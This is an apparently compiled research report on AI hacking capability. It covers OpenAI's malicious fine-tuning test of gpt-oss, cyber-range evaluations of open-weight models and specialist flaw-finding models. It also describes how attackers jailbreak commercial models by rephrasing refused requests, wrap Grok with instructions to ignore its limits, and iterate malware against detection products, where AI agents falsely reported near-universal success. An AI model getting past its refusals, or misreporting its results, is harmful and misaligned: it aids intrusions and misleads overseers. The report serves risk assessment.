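success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt. If α is 1, the formula is the ordinary one for independent attempts. A value below 1 means that repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way, so each new one helps less. With α at 0.5, 100 attempts would help only as much as 10 independent ones. From their fit, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75%. This is an extrapolation, so the exact number is unreliable. They consider hundreds of attempts feasible for a well-funded attacker who privately searches public code for flaws, but a deterrent for anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

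### OpenAI's explanation

Fine-tuning had worked better in biology, the other half of the study. Most of the gain there came from removing refusals and teaching the model to use a web browser, and neither helped much with hacking. The model had never refused the hacking tests. It did not try the browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing found something helpful in only 4%.

"Never refused" may be slightly too strong. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of an open-weight coding model, also tested the released gpt-oss-120b on Cybench. Meta saw several "soft refusals", in which the model described a strategy without carrying it out, and suggests that these may have contributed to its failure on all the hardest challenges. Soft refusals are unlikely to explain OpenAI's result, though, because OpenAI also tested a version trained to comply with every request,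 and that version also did no better than o3.

Most of the failures OpenAI examined had little to do with security knowledge. The model misjudged time limits, wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, ignored useful hints, or gave up on a promising approach and guessed. Because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for general tool use, Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more training on hacking did not fix these faults.

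Earlier training must be the main reason. gpt-oss had already picked up the habits that are easy to learn, and 264 more exercises could not fix the faults that remained. Weak general skills cannot be the whole explanation, because practice in a terminal ought to improve them, and they were the first thing to improve in the cryptography experiment by Muzsai and his co-authors.

OpenAI's later models fit this account. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI pointed to the models' growing ability to work on their own for longer, which is a general skill. The comparison is only suggestive, since the newer model may also have had more security training. If general skill is the bottleneck, improving an open-weight model at ordinary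 programming might raise its hacking ability more than OpenAI's worst-case training did.

### Why small models gained more

Reinforcement learning and imitation together took the TU Wien model from 40.8% to 93.3%. That model had only 4 billion parameters, compared with 117 billion for gpt-oss-120b. A small model with many recurring errors has more to gain from training, so the difference in gains supports OpenAI's explanation. But the two experiments also differed in other ways that would have produced a similar difference.

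The TU Wien model did best on the types of mistakes it was trained on and rarely solved the one type kept out of its training. OpenAI tested its model on harder challenges than those it was trained on, so the gain might have been larger on new challenges only as difficult as the training ones.

The measure of success matters at least as much. TU Wien reported success per attempt, while OpenAI's main figure allowed 12 attempts. If training raises a model's chance of solving a challenge from 20% to 60% per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts rises only from 93% to nearly 100%. Most of what reinforcement learning added at TU Wien was this kind of gain in reliability, which OpenAI's measure would barely show.

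The training challenges may also have been too easy. The training set included high-school challenges, which OpenAI had stopped reporting as a measure of risk because they were too easy for its models. The number of useful challenges may therefore have been well below 264. The small number alone does not explain the result, because CTF-Dojo reported clear gains from a few hundred successful attempts.

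Extensive earlier training does not rule out further gains either. The Hacker News (2026) reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a closed OpenAI model specially trained to write exploits, beat OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym but did worse at finding and reporting flaws in an open-ended search. Sol presumably had at least as much general training as gpt-oss, so better-chosen tasks can still improve a strong model at a narrow job. The gpt-oss training set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software.

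Earlier training is the most plausible single reason for the small gain, but OpenAI's experiment cannot separate its effect from the effects of which tasks were chosen and how success was counted. It would help to take a model of similar size that has had little reinforcement learning and train it on the same 264 challenges.

### What OpenAI admitted and what METR asked for

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case. They point to the narrow training set and to their simple set-up, in which one agent used a terminal and a browser. Other researchers have had better results from systems that track progress and delegate parts of the task to other agents. An attacker might also add missing knowledge by training the model on more text before the reinforcement learning. The error margins on the hacking tests were several percentage points wide, so the tests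 could not detect a small gain.

OpenAI had asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: the nonprofits METR and SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations between them, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, made 17 of the recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. By METR's account, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's own table comes to eight:

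| Subject of recommendation | Made by METR | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out more of the model's ability | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the urgent recommendations. For example, OpenAI added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and separated refusals from real failures in its results. The reviewers also asked it to use a stronger method of choosing among several outputs on every test. OpenAI declined because it had already tried this in part and expected little further gain.

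The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for a "High" rating. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model is High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI replied that it judges this from all the evidence together. It later said that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not show them to METR. OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be below High partly because it scored below o3, which OpenAI had itself rated below High. This argument has a gap, because outsiders can check the scores but not where the threshold for High lies.

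METR's review supports the hacking results less than it supports the method in general. METR first saw an early draft with results for a different model, o4-mini, and OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments afterwards. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that its staff could carry out within 14 business days. None of the six urgent recommendations was for harder or more varied hacking exercises. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It made one material edit at OpenAI's request, to remove a reference to the confidential draft, and says its conclusions did not change.

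METR also notes that it was not asked to consider groups better funded than the assumed attacker, such as a start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights at no cost.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the additional risk a release creates, given what people can already do with existing models and tools. Absolute risk is the danger of the capability itself, whether or not it is already available elsewhere.

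The argument for judging a release by its marginal risk is that withholding a model does little good if attackers can already download an equally capable one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept this reasoning and recommend comparing each new model with existing tools. But the estimated marginal risk depends on which tools are used for comparison, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that a shared baseline is often hard to establish.

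In OpenAI's biology tests, for example, SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight model for comparison. Alibaba then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and OpenAI found both competitive with its fine-tuned model. These open-weight releases lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss. That risk may have been lower still, since OpenAI had not fine-tuned the rival models.

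For hacking, OpenAI made no such comparison. Its only baseline was o3, whose weights were not public. In the later conference version of the paper, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss is limited, but the hacking half of the study supports this only indirectly. Meta's figures provide part of the missing comparison. With ten attempts per challenge, the released gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of Cybench's 40 challenges, compared with 10 for Qwen3-Coder and 7 for Llama 4 Maverick, two open-weight models already available. As released, gpt-oss seems to have added little to what an attacker could already download.

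A marginal test can allow a large increase in capability if it happens in small steps. Suppose the best open-weight model succeeds at 20% of some set of attacks, everyone regards 50% as dangerous, and developers release a model if it beats the best existing one by no more than five points. If each new model is four points better than the last, every release passes, and the eighth reaches 52%. Nobody can withdraw the earlier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that acceptable increases can add up to a substantial one.

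A stricter rule that allowed no improvement at all would stop progress in open-weight models, and it still could not fully stop the drift, because a test with an error margin of several points cannot detect a two-point increase. Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

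The baseline has already moved in this way, and OpenAI's release is now part of the standard that later releases have to meet. Meta judged its Code World Model safe to release because it performed at or below the level of three other open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b. Meta's model did not raise the level further.

Closed models have also become more capable, so a score below the best closed model no longer implies a low absolute risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the smallest, as High in cybersecurity. For a later model, OpenAI could not rule out Critical, the level above High. An open-weight model could now trail the leading closed models by a wide margin and still be High.

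### Has anyone repeated the test?

It is unclear whether any other developer has repeated OpenAI's test in full. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Meta acknowledged that a more comprehensive assessment would include such fine-tuning, and said it intended to try this on future open models.

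That assumption is weak because only one expert has to do the work. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Avery's malware model and the $121 run at TU Wien also show that useful training doesn't require a large team. Comparing models as released also doesn't establish which would be most dangerous after training, because the gains from training in published experiments range from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points.

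Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers a family of open-weight models released after OpenAI's study. Google tested them without external safety filters and found few violations of its content policies. The report's account of safety testing mentions no attempt to train the models for harmful tasks, so the results only show how the unmodified models behave.

Even so, support for the test as a standard has grown. Tse and his co-authors, from Z.ai and the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI, call worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a "necessary step" before an open-weight release. They describe how Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, but their account includes no results from a malicious fine-tuning test.

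OpenAI's near-zero gain is therefore not a substitute for testing newer models. Some of these are far better at hacking as released than gpt-oss was after training, so even a small gain would start from a more dangerous level. They may also occasionally succeed at tasks where gpt-oss always failed, and reinforcement learning needs some successes to work.

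## Do trained specialists still beat general-purpose models?

Small specialist models still match or beat much larger general-purpose models on some narrow defensive tasks, usually at a small fraction of the cost. The evidence that they are more capable is weaker, because their makers ran most of the tests and general-purpose models improved so quickly in 2026. By December, an unmodified open-weight model could take over simulated company networks about as often as a closed model Anthropic released in June. It is unclear whether a specialist trained to write evasive malware would still have the advantage Avery measured in 2025.

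### How far open-weight models trail

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, it put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

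| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Type of test | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (tested in December) | Claude Mythos 5 | New cyber ranges | 4.5 months |

GLM-5.2 kept up better on single skills than on long attacks, and the difference was larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on short tasks, but on the 32-step range "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when new. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

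DeepSeek V4 Pro was also much cheaper than Opus 4.5. On tasks that both models always solved, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus. A full run on the range cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for Opus, so an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. But extra runs only help if the model sometimes gets past the point where it usually stalls.

If closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model can be only a few months behind and still be much weaker. This was the case in July, when UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 a week after its release. On "The Last Ones", the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, while K3 reached step 17. On ExploitBench, the test built on browser flaws, those models averaged 76.2% and K3 averaged 32.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen,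 2026).

K3 was nevertheless a clear advance on GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the range on average. Four publicly released closed models had completed the range before K3's single complete attack, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had tested to complete one of its multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had completed one, and closed models began to do so early in 2026, so open-weight models again followed within months. K3 had no confirmed success on Irregular's hardest tests, which involve open-ended research into flaws in real systems. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long operations than to a lack of security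 knowledge.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5

In December AISI used its three new ranges to compare Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had released in October, with Claude Mythos 5. Both models used the same tools. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 but ran Kimi as released. Kimi refused none of the tasks.

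"Doing Life" simulates a small company that follows basic security guidance and runs antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. In the advanced version, the model starts outside the network with no password, the machines have up-to-date software, and the only way in is a vulnerable website that the designers left exposed. In "Zero Energy", the hardest range, the designers planted no route.

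| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 attempts, average step 20 | 2 of 10 attempts, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 attempts | 0 of 10 attempts, best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 attempts | 0 of 12 attempts |

These results support AISI's description of the two models as comparable, but they don't show that Kimi is better. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. The similar average progress is better evidence that the models are close. On Zero Energy, 12 failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26% for either model, so the models could still differ there.

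Both were well behind the two OpenAI models that had solved Zero Energy in tests AISI reported a week earlier. Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model.

The length of the gap also depends on which closed model Kimi is compared with. Mythos 5 came out in June, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes it as only a modest improvement over Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks, and AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on the new ranges, Kimi was about six months behind rather than four and a half. Attackers who wanted Kimi's weights had to wait another month. Both estimates are consistent with AISI's conclusion that the gap had "broadly held".

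Even with a stable gap, more dangerous abilities keep becoming available to everyone. Martin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. By November, anyone could download a model that performed about as well on these ranges. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the best closed models of late 2026 during 2027. Adding AISI's estimated gap of four to seven months to the date of the Zero Energy result, 1 December, gives a similar date, between April and July 2027.

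#### What an attack costs

AISI's figure of about $42 per successful Kimi run seems to cover only the successful runs. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would pay about $140 per success on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Failed runs may well cost more, since a model that never reaches the goal can use up its whole 200-million-token budget. Even several hundred dollars is little compared with what a criminal group might earn from a company's network.

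As on "The Last Ones", no human or automated defenders responded to the attack, and triggering alerts carried no penalty. The simulated companies also used no cloud services, unlike many real ones. AISI therefore cautions that the Doing Life results don't necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network. They are, however, strong evidence that a freely available general-purpose model can sometimes carry out a complete attack without human help on a small network with ordinary protections and known weaknesses.

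### Small models that find flaws

Companies have built many of the recent specialist security models for defence. These models look for flaws in source code so that its owners can repair them. Attackers also need to find flaws, but a model that finds them well may be unable to exploit them.

Cisco's Antares is a good example of what training can do for a very small model. Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) describe three versions in *Antares*, with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, all based on IBM's Granite models. The researchers first used imitation to teach the models about security and how to search a codebase. They then used reinforcement learning on programs with known flaws, with a reward based largely on whether the model named the right files.

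Their test has 500 tasks drawn from 290 real software projects. The model gets a general description of a type of weakness and can issue up to 15 commands to search the project before naming the files that contain the flaw. The main measure, the F1 score, combines precision, the share of named files that are correct, with recall, the share of flawed files that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

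If two files are flawed and a model names three files, only one of which is flawed, its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 score is 0.4. Cisco calculated these scores for each task and averaged them.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 0.310 | 0.221 | 0.229 |
| Antares, 3 billion parameters | 0.303 | 0.221 | 0.223 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 0.305 | 0.211 | 0.221 |
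| Antares, 1 billion parameters | 0.262 | 0.224 | 0.209 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.226 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.190 | 0.153 | 0.152 |
| GPT-5 | 0.062 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

The largest Antares model effectively tied with GPT-5.5 and beat GLM-5.2, an open-weight model more than 200 times its size. The Granite models it was built on had scored close to zero. Part of the gain from training came from learning to use the tools at all, because the untrained models produced unusable output when they had to work through a series of commands.

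Antares still missed most of the flawed files, as did every other model. Cisco had also trained it with the same kinds of tools as the test and a similar command limit, an advantage the general-purpose models lacked. A general-purpose model might do better with more commands, just as Claude Opus 4.7 overtook the small TU Wien model when given more rounds. Every project in these results contained a flaw, so the scores don't measure how often Antares would raise a false alarm on repaired code.

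Its cost advantage is much clearer. Cisco ran all 500 tasks in about 15 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip for less than a dollar, and estimates that the same work would cost more than $100 with a leading closed model.

### Microsoft's specialist and the system around it

Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is larger, with 137 billion parameters, though it uses only about 5 billion of them for each token. Microsoft fine-tuned it from one of its own coding models, and the *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Data Card* confirms that the training included reinforcement learning. The model isn't open-weight, and approved customers can use it only inside MDASH, a Microsoft system in which many AI agents find, check and help repair software flaws.

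Microsoft announced that MDASH with the new model had scored 95.95% on CyberGym, a benchmark of about 1,500 known flaws in real software. The four rival systems in its chart scored between 83.2% and 85.6%. But Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, later clarified that the result depends heavily on the scoring rule:

| What counts as success | Microsoft's score |
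|---|---|
| Any crash, including one from a different flaw | 95.95% |
| At least one of several answers triggers a known flaw in the test | 90.4% |
| A single final answer triggers a known flaw in the test | 86.3% |

Under the first rule, Microsoft leads the best rival in the chart by more than ten percentage points. If the rivals' scores came from the strictest rule, the lead would be less than one point. The announcement doesn't specify which rule produced the rivals' scores, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

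The scores also measure the whole system, in which MAI-Cyber-1-Flash handles up to 90% of the tasks and a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, handles the hardest ones. Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that replacing 80% of the models in MDASH with the specialist raised the score from 88.4% to 95.95%. However, Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* describes a version of MDASH that reached 96.5% with its existing models after engineers improved how the system prepared and searched the code. The increase therefore can't safely be credited to the specialist. A lower price is the better-supported benefit, since Microsoft says the new combination costs half as much as its best previous one and scores about the same.

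The specialist did much worse without the rest of the system. It scored 31.4% on CVEBench, which tests whether a model can exploit real flaws in web applications, and zero in all three categories of ExploitGym. Refusals may explain some of the low scores, because Microsoft tested the safety-trained version, which was designed to be cautious about ambiguous requests. Even so, the results provide no evidence that the model's skill at finding flaws as part of MDASH carries over to writing attacks.

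Microsoft announced a successor, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, in November. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026) reports that the model solved 92.3% of 813 tasks on a related benchmark, compared with 91.5% for a larger rival, at less than 2% of the cost per task. The difference in tasks solved is only six or seven and could easily be chance, but the difference in cost is too large for that. Microsoft had excluded another 92 tasks because they overlapped with the model's training data, which makes the result more credible. The cost figures come from Microsoft's own tests and don't show what customers would pay.

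### Fewer false alarms

A specialist can also be useful because it makes different mistakes. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) compared six general-purpose models with specialists from their own company, SuperIntel. The company had further trained an open-weight 80-billion-parameter model to make one version for defence and one for attack.

The defensive version flagged 9.7% of harmless code samples as vulnerable, while the general-purpose models flagged between 15% and 46%. A security team has to investigate each false alarm. However, the published rates imply that the test contained only 72 harmless samples, of which the specialist flagged seven and the best general-purpose model 11. That difference could be due to chance, although the difference from the worst models almost certainly isn't.

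The specialist reduced false alarms partly by flagging samples less readily. It missed about 12 of the 78 vulnerable samples, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed six. Which model is better depends on whether a missed flaw or a false alarm is worse for the user.

In a separate test on web applications, general-purpose models found only 4% to 8% of the flaws on their own and 10% to 19% with security tools. Agents that followed a structured testing procedure detected more than half of the flaws within each type. Dahiya and colleagues could run these agents with Claude or Gemini as well as with their own specialist model. Much of a specialised security product's advantage may therefore come from the testing procedure, which a user can change without training the model.

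### The case for specialists

Microsoft's *Optimizing the frontier* argues that a company rarely needs a leading general-purpose model for every task, and that a model tuned for one product can match or exceed it for much less money. The evidence for savings is good for work that a company repeats many thousands of times, such as scanning code. Cisco and Microsoft have reason to choose flattering comparisons, but they report costs fifty or a hundred times lower, so the savings would be large even if the figures were heavily exaggerated.

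The saving often matters less to an attacker. Someone who needs to get into one valuable network can afford $420 for a successful run. Cost matters more to an attacker who wants to try thousands of targets, but cheap general-purpose models also work for that. At TU Wien, the trained model was far cheaper than Claude but only a quarter of a cent cheaper per success than DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Privacy is more a reason to choose a small model than a specialised one. A company can run Antares on one graphics chip and keep its source code in-house. An open-weight general-purpose model offers the same privacy in principle, but a very large one needs far more hardware. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter, while the largest Antares model needs only about 6 gigabytes for its weights at two bytes per parameter. Training makes the small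 model good enough to use on a narrow task.

Restrictions on general-purpose models used to be another strong reason to train a specialist. In SuperIntel's tests, GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three of every five runs. Avery built his malware model for a task that large developers forbid. But a user can now avoid many refusals without training a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks either. Specialists aren't necessarily more permissive, and Microsoft's may refuse legitimate defensive requests more often than its users would like.

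### Can general progress catch up?

Cisco's own results are some of the best evidence for the opposing view, that general progress soon overtakes narrow training. GPT-5 scored 0.048 on Cisco's test and GPT-5.5 scored 0.221, more than four times as much, without any training by Cisco. GPT-5's score may understate its ability, since the smaller GPT-5 Mini scored twice as high. But the GPT-6 models, which Cisco's comparison doesn't include, would easily pass Antares if they improved on GPT-5.5 by even a fraction of its gain over GPT-5.

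Microsoft saw something similar when it tried newer models on the 52 CyberGym tasks that its system had failed. A combination including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 19. Using GPT-5.5 for the last stage raised this to 21, and GPT-5.5-cyber, a security version of the same model, raised it to 23. Two extra tasks are too few to show that the security version was better. The larger improvement came from newer models, mainly because they described possible flaws more precisely.

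The developer of a specialist can also start again from a better general-purpose model. Microsoft announced its second specialist less than four months after releasing the first. General progress can therefore make any particular specialist obsolete without making specialisation pointless. The value of specialising depends on how much narrow training still adds to the best available starting model, and how long that gain lasts.

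For defensive scanning, training still seems worthwhile because a small model can roughly match a much larger one. The case for training is weaker for long network attacks, because an unmodified general-purpose model now carries out some of them and the small specialists have no published results on the same ranges. Training gpt-oss for hacking also added little in OpenAI's experiment, though gpt-oss is much weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

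K3.1 Pro might benefit more from such training. It already succeeds in some attempts at Doing Life, so reinforcement learning would have successes to work from, but it needs to succeed more reliably. At TU Wien, reinforcement learning mainly turned occasional success into regular success. But the TU Wien exercises took at most 60 rounds, while an attack on one of AISI's ranges can use up to 200 million tokens. Training on attempts of that length would be far more expensive and might not produce the same gain.

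### The comparisons that would settle it

Cisco, Microsoft and SuperIntel each tested their own specialised models, while AISI tested general-purpose models on different tasks, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Measuring what specialisation still adds would require testing a leading open-weight model before and after training on hacking tasks, with refusals removed in both cases. Both versions should get the same number of attempts and the same budget, and the test should include tasks unlike those used in training. An organisation with no stake in the result should run it.

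A new comparison would be most useful for malware. Avery's model evaded Microsoft's product in about 8% of attempts, but the general-purpose models he compared it with, including DeepSeek's R1, are now far out of date. According to CAISI, the original R1 scored 16.7% on the professional hacking challenges in Cybench, an updated version scored 35.5%, and Moonshot's later Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0%. Higher scores on hacking challenges don't prove that a model writes more evasive malware, but they make it unsafe to assume that general-purpose models still evade Microsoft's product only 1% of the time.

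The 2026 evaluations are relevant to this question but do not answer it. Microsoft tested whether MAI-Cyber-1-Flash could generate malware but gives no score in the model card. AISI found that both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 could work around the antivirus software on Doing Life. General-purpose models can therefore sometimes complete an attack despite such software, but this result does not measure how often a program they write would go undetected. A model may also get around antivirus software without writing new malware.

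A direct test would run Avery's model, a newly trained specialist and several current general-purpose models on the same task against the same up-to-date security product. If the new specialist clearly beat the general-purpose models, narrow training would still add something that general progress had not. If the general-purpose models matched it, an attacker would have little reason to spend three months on training. Including Avery's model would also show how much of its 8% remained after more than a year of changes to the product.

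## Do real attackers train their own models?

As of December 2026, no public evidence confirms that a criminal group or government has used reinforcement learning to train a model for hacking. The attackers that AI companies and security firms have caught mostly used commercial models, often through stolen accounts, and some used open-weight models. This is fairly good evidence about ordinary criminals but much weaker evidence about governments and their contractors, which could train a model on their own computers without anyone outside noticing.

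### Jailbroken, relabelled, fine-tuned and trained models

Press reports on "hacker AI" often run together four things that differ in how much anyone has changed the model.

| What the attacker uses | Has anyone changed the weights? | Public evidence of attackers doing this |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken commercial model | No | Many confirmed cases |
| "Uncensored" service sold to criminals | Often not | Many advertisements, and several products exposed as existing models under new names |
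| Fine-tuned open-weight model | Yes | Criminals run copies without refusals, but no well-documented case of an attacker adding skill |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning for attacks | Yes | None confirmed |

Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, usually through the wording of a request. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes how a young man in Ethiopia used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The research group OALABS had obtained his working files. His prompts were often vague, and the models did most of the technical work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got the help he wanted by rephrasing. An attacker who meets so little resistance doesn't need a specially trained model.

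Criminals sell "uncensored" models under names such as WormGPT. The original WormGPT was based on GPT-J, an early open model. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025) describes two later products with the same name, one running on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral and the other on xAI's Grok. In The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, the researchers said the Grok version appeared to be "a wrapper on top of Grok", meaning a program that forwards the user's requests to Grok with instructions to ignore its limits.

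A seller's claim to have built a custom model is poor evidence that one exists. Xanthorox's sellers advertised it as a custom AI running on their own machines, but the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. Google disabled the accounts involved, so it was in a good position to know. Such offers were still appearing in August, when *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) reported on a new one that the security company Trellix had found.

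Criminals who run open-weight models themselves often install copies modified not to refuse requests. Those copies count as fine-tuned, but removing refusals doesn't make a model more skilled. Check Point, a security company, followed criminal forums in January and February 2026 and found that fine-tuning "remains aspirational" there. Forum users complained of invented answers and of hardware costing from $5,000 to more than $50,000. Google likewise concluded in February that attackers struggle to develop custom models.

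Open-weight models have improved considerably since then. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* for the first half of 2026 describes "commoditized access" to open-source AI among criminals. In July, attackers used such models against Taiwan's government in a nearly autonomous operation, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. They cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records in about four days. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that they built their system on two publicly available agent platforms. Experts suspect a Chinese operator, but neither Taiwan nor Dream, the Israeli firm that investigated, has confirmed this.

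Developers openly train models on hacking tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise in controlled environments to get better at finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses Z.ai of building capture-the-flag challenges from public vulnerability data and harvesting a leading American model's solutions to them. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so this accusation needs outside confirmation. Either way, an attacker who downloads GLM-5.3 benefits from Z.ai's training without training a model.

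### Using feedback without training

An attacker can learn from a security product's verdicts without changing a model's weights. In 2026 the security company Sophos found an attacker using general-purpose AI tools, including Claude Opus 4.5, to develop malware and test it against endpoint detection products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. In *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, Sophos reports that people directed the work and reviewed the results, and links the activity to known ransomware attacks and data theft.

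After repeated revisions, the attacker's AI agents reported almost universal success. Sophos found that the recorded test output did not necessarily support this, and Sophos could not explain the discrepancy. Sophos has a commercial interest in doubting that its product failed, but AI agents' reports of their own success are also unreliable. The case shows that criminals use detection results this way, but not how well it works.

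In the Sophos case, people and an unmodified model used the verdicts to revise particular programs. Reinforcement learning would have used the same verdicts to change the model, so that its next program was more likely to succeed. The attacker gained some tested malware, which may be all that someone planning a few attacks wants, but the model did not get better at writing it.

A rough calculation shows how many successes it takes to justify training. Avery's trained model evaded Defender about once in 12.5 attempts, compared with perhaps once in 100 for the general-purpose models of the time. Suppose each attempt costs ten cents. The trained model then saves $8.75 per success, so it takes about 170 successes to recover the $1,500 spent on computing. If three months of an expert's time costs another $30,000, it takes 3,600. If revising failed programs works better than starting over each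 time, the untrained model would need fewer than 100 attempts per success, and it would take even more successes to recover the cost of training.

Governments can use feedback in the same way. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group used Claude to revise its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic considers the group consistent with Midnight Blizzard. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A state intelligence service could presumably afford to train a small model, but this group relied on an American company's commercial model.

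Attackers can also give a general-purpose model specialised knowledge without training it. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that some attackers were experimenting with a reference collection, condensed from more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases, which the model reads while it works. The collection supplies some of what fine-tuning would teach, and the attacker can reuse it with a better model when one comes out.

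### The routes compared

| Route | Skill needed | Main cost | What the provider can see | Upkeep as defences change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model, own account | Low to moderate | Usage fees | Every request | The developer improves the model but may ban the account |
| Commercial model, stolen access | Moderate | The victim pays | Every request, under the victim's name | Access ends when the victim or provider notices |
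| "Uncensored" criminal service | Low | The seller's fee and the risk of fraud | Often every request, because a commercial model does the work | Depends on the seller |
| Open-weight model as released | Moderate | Hardware | Nothing, if the attacker runs it privately | The attacker can download a newer model |
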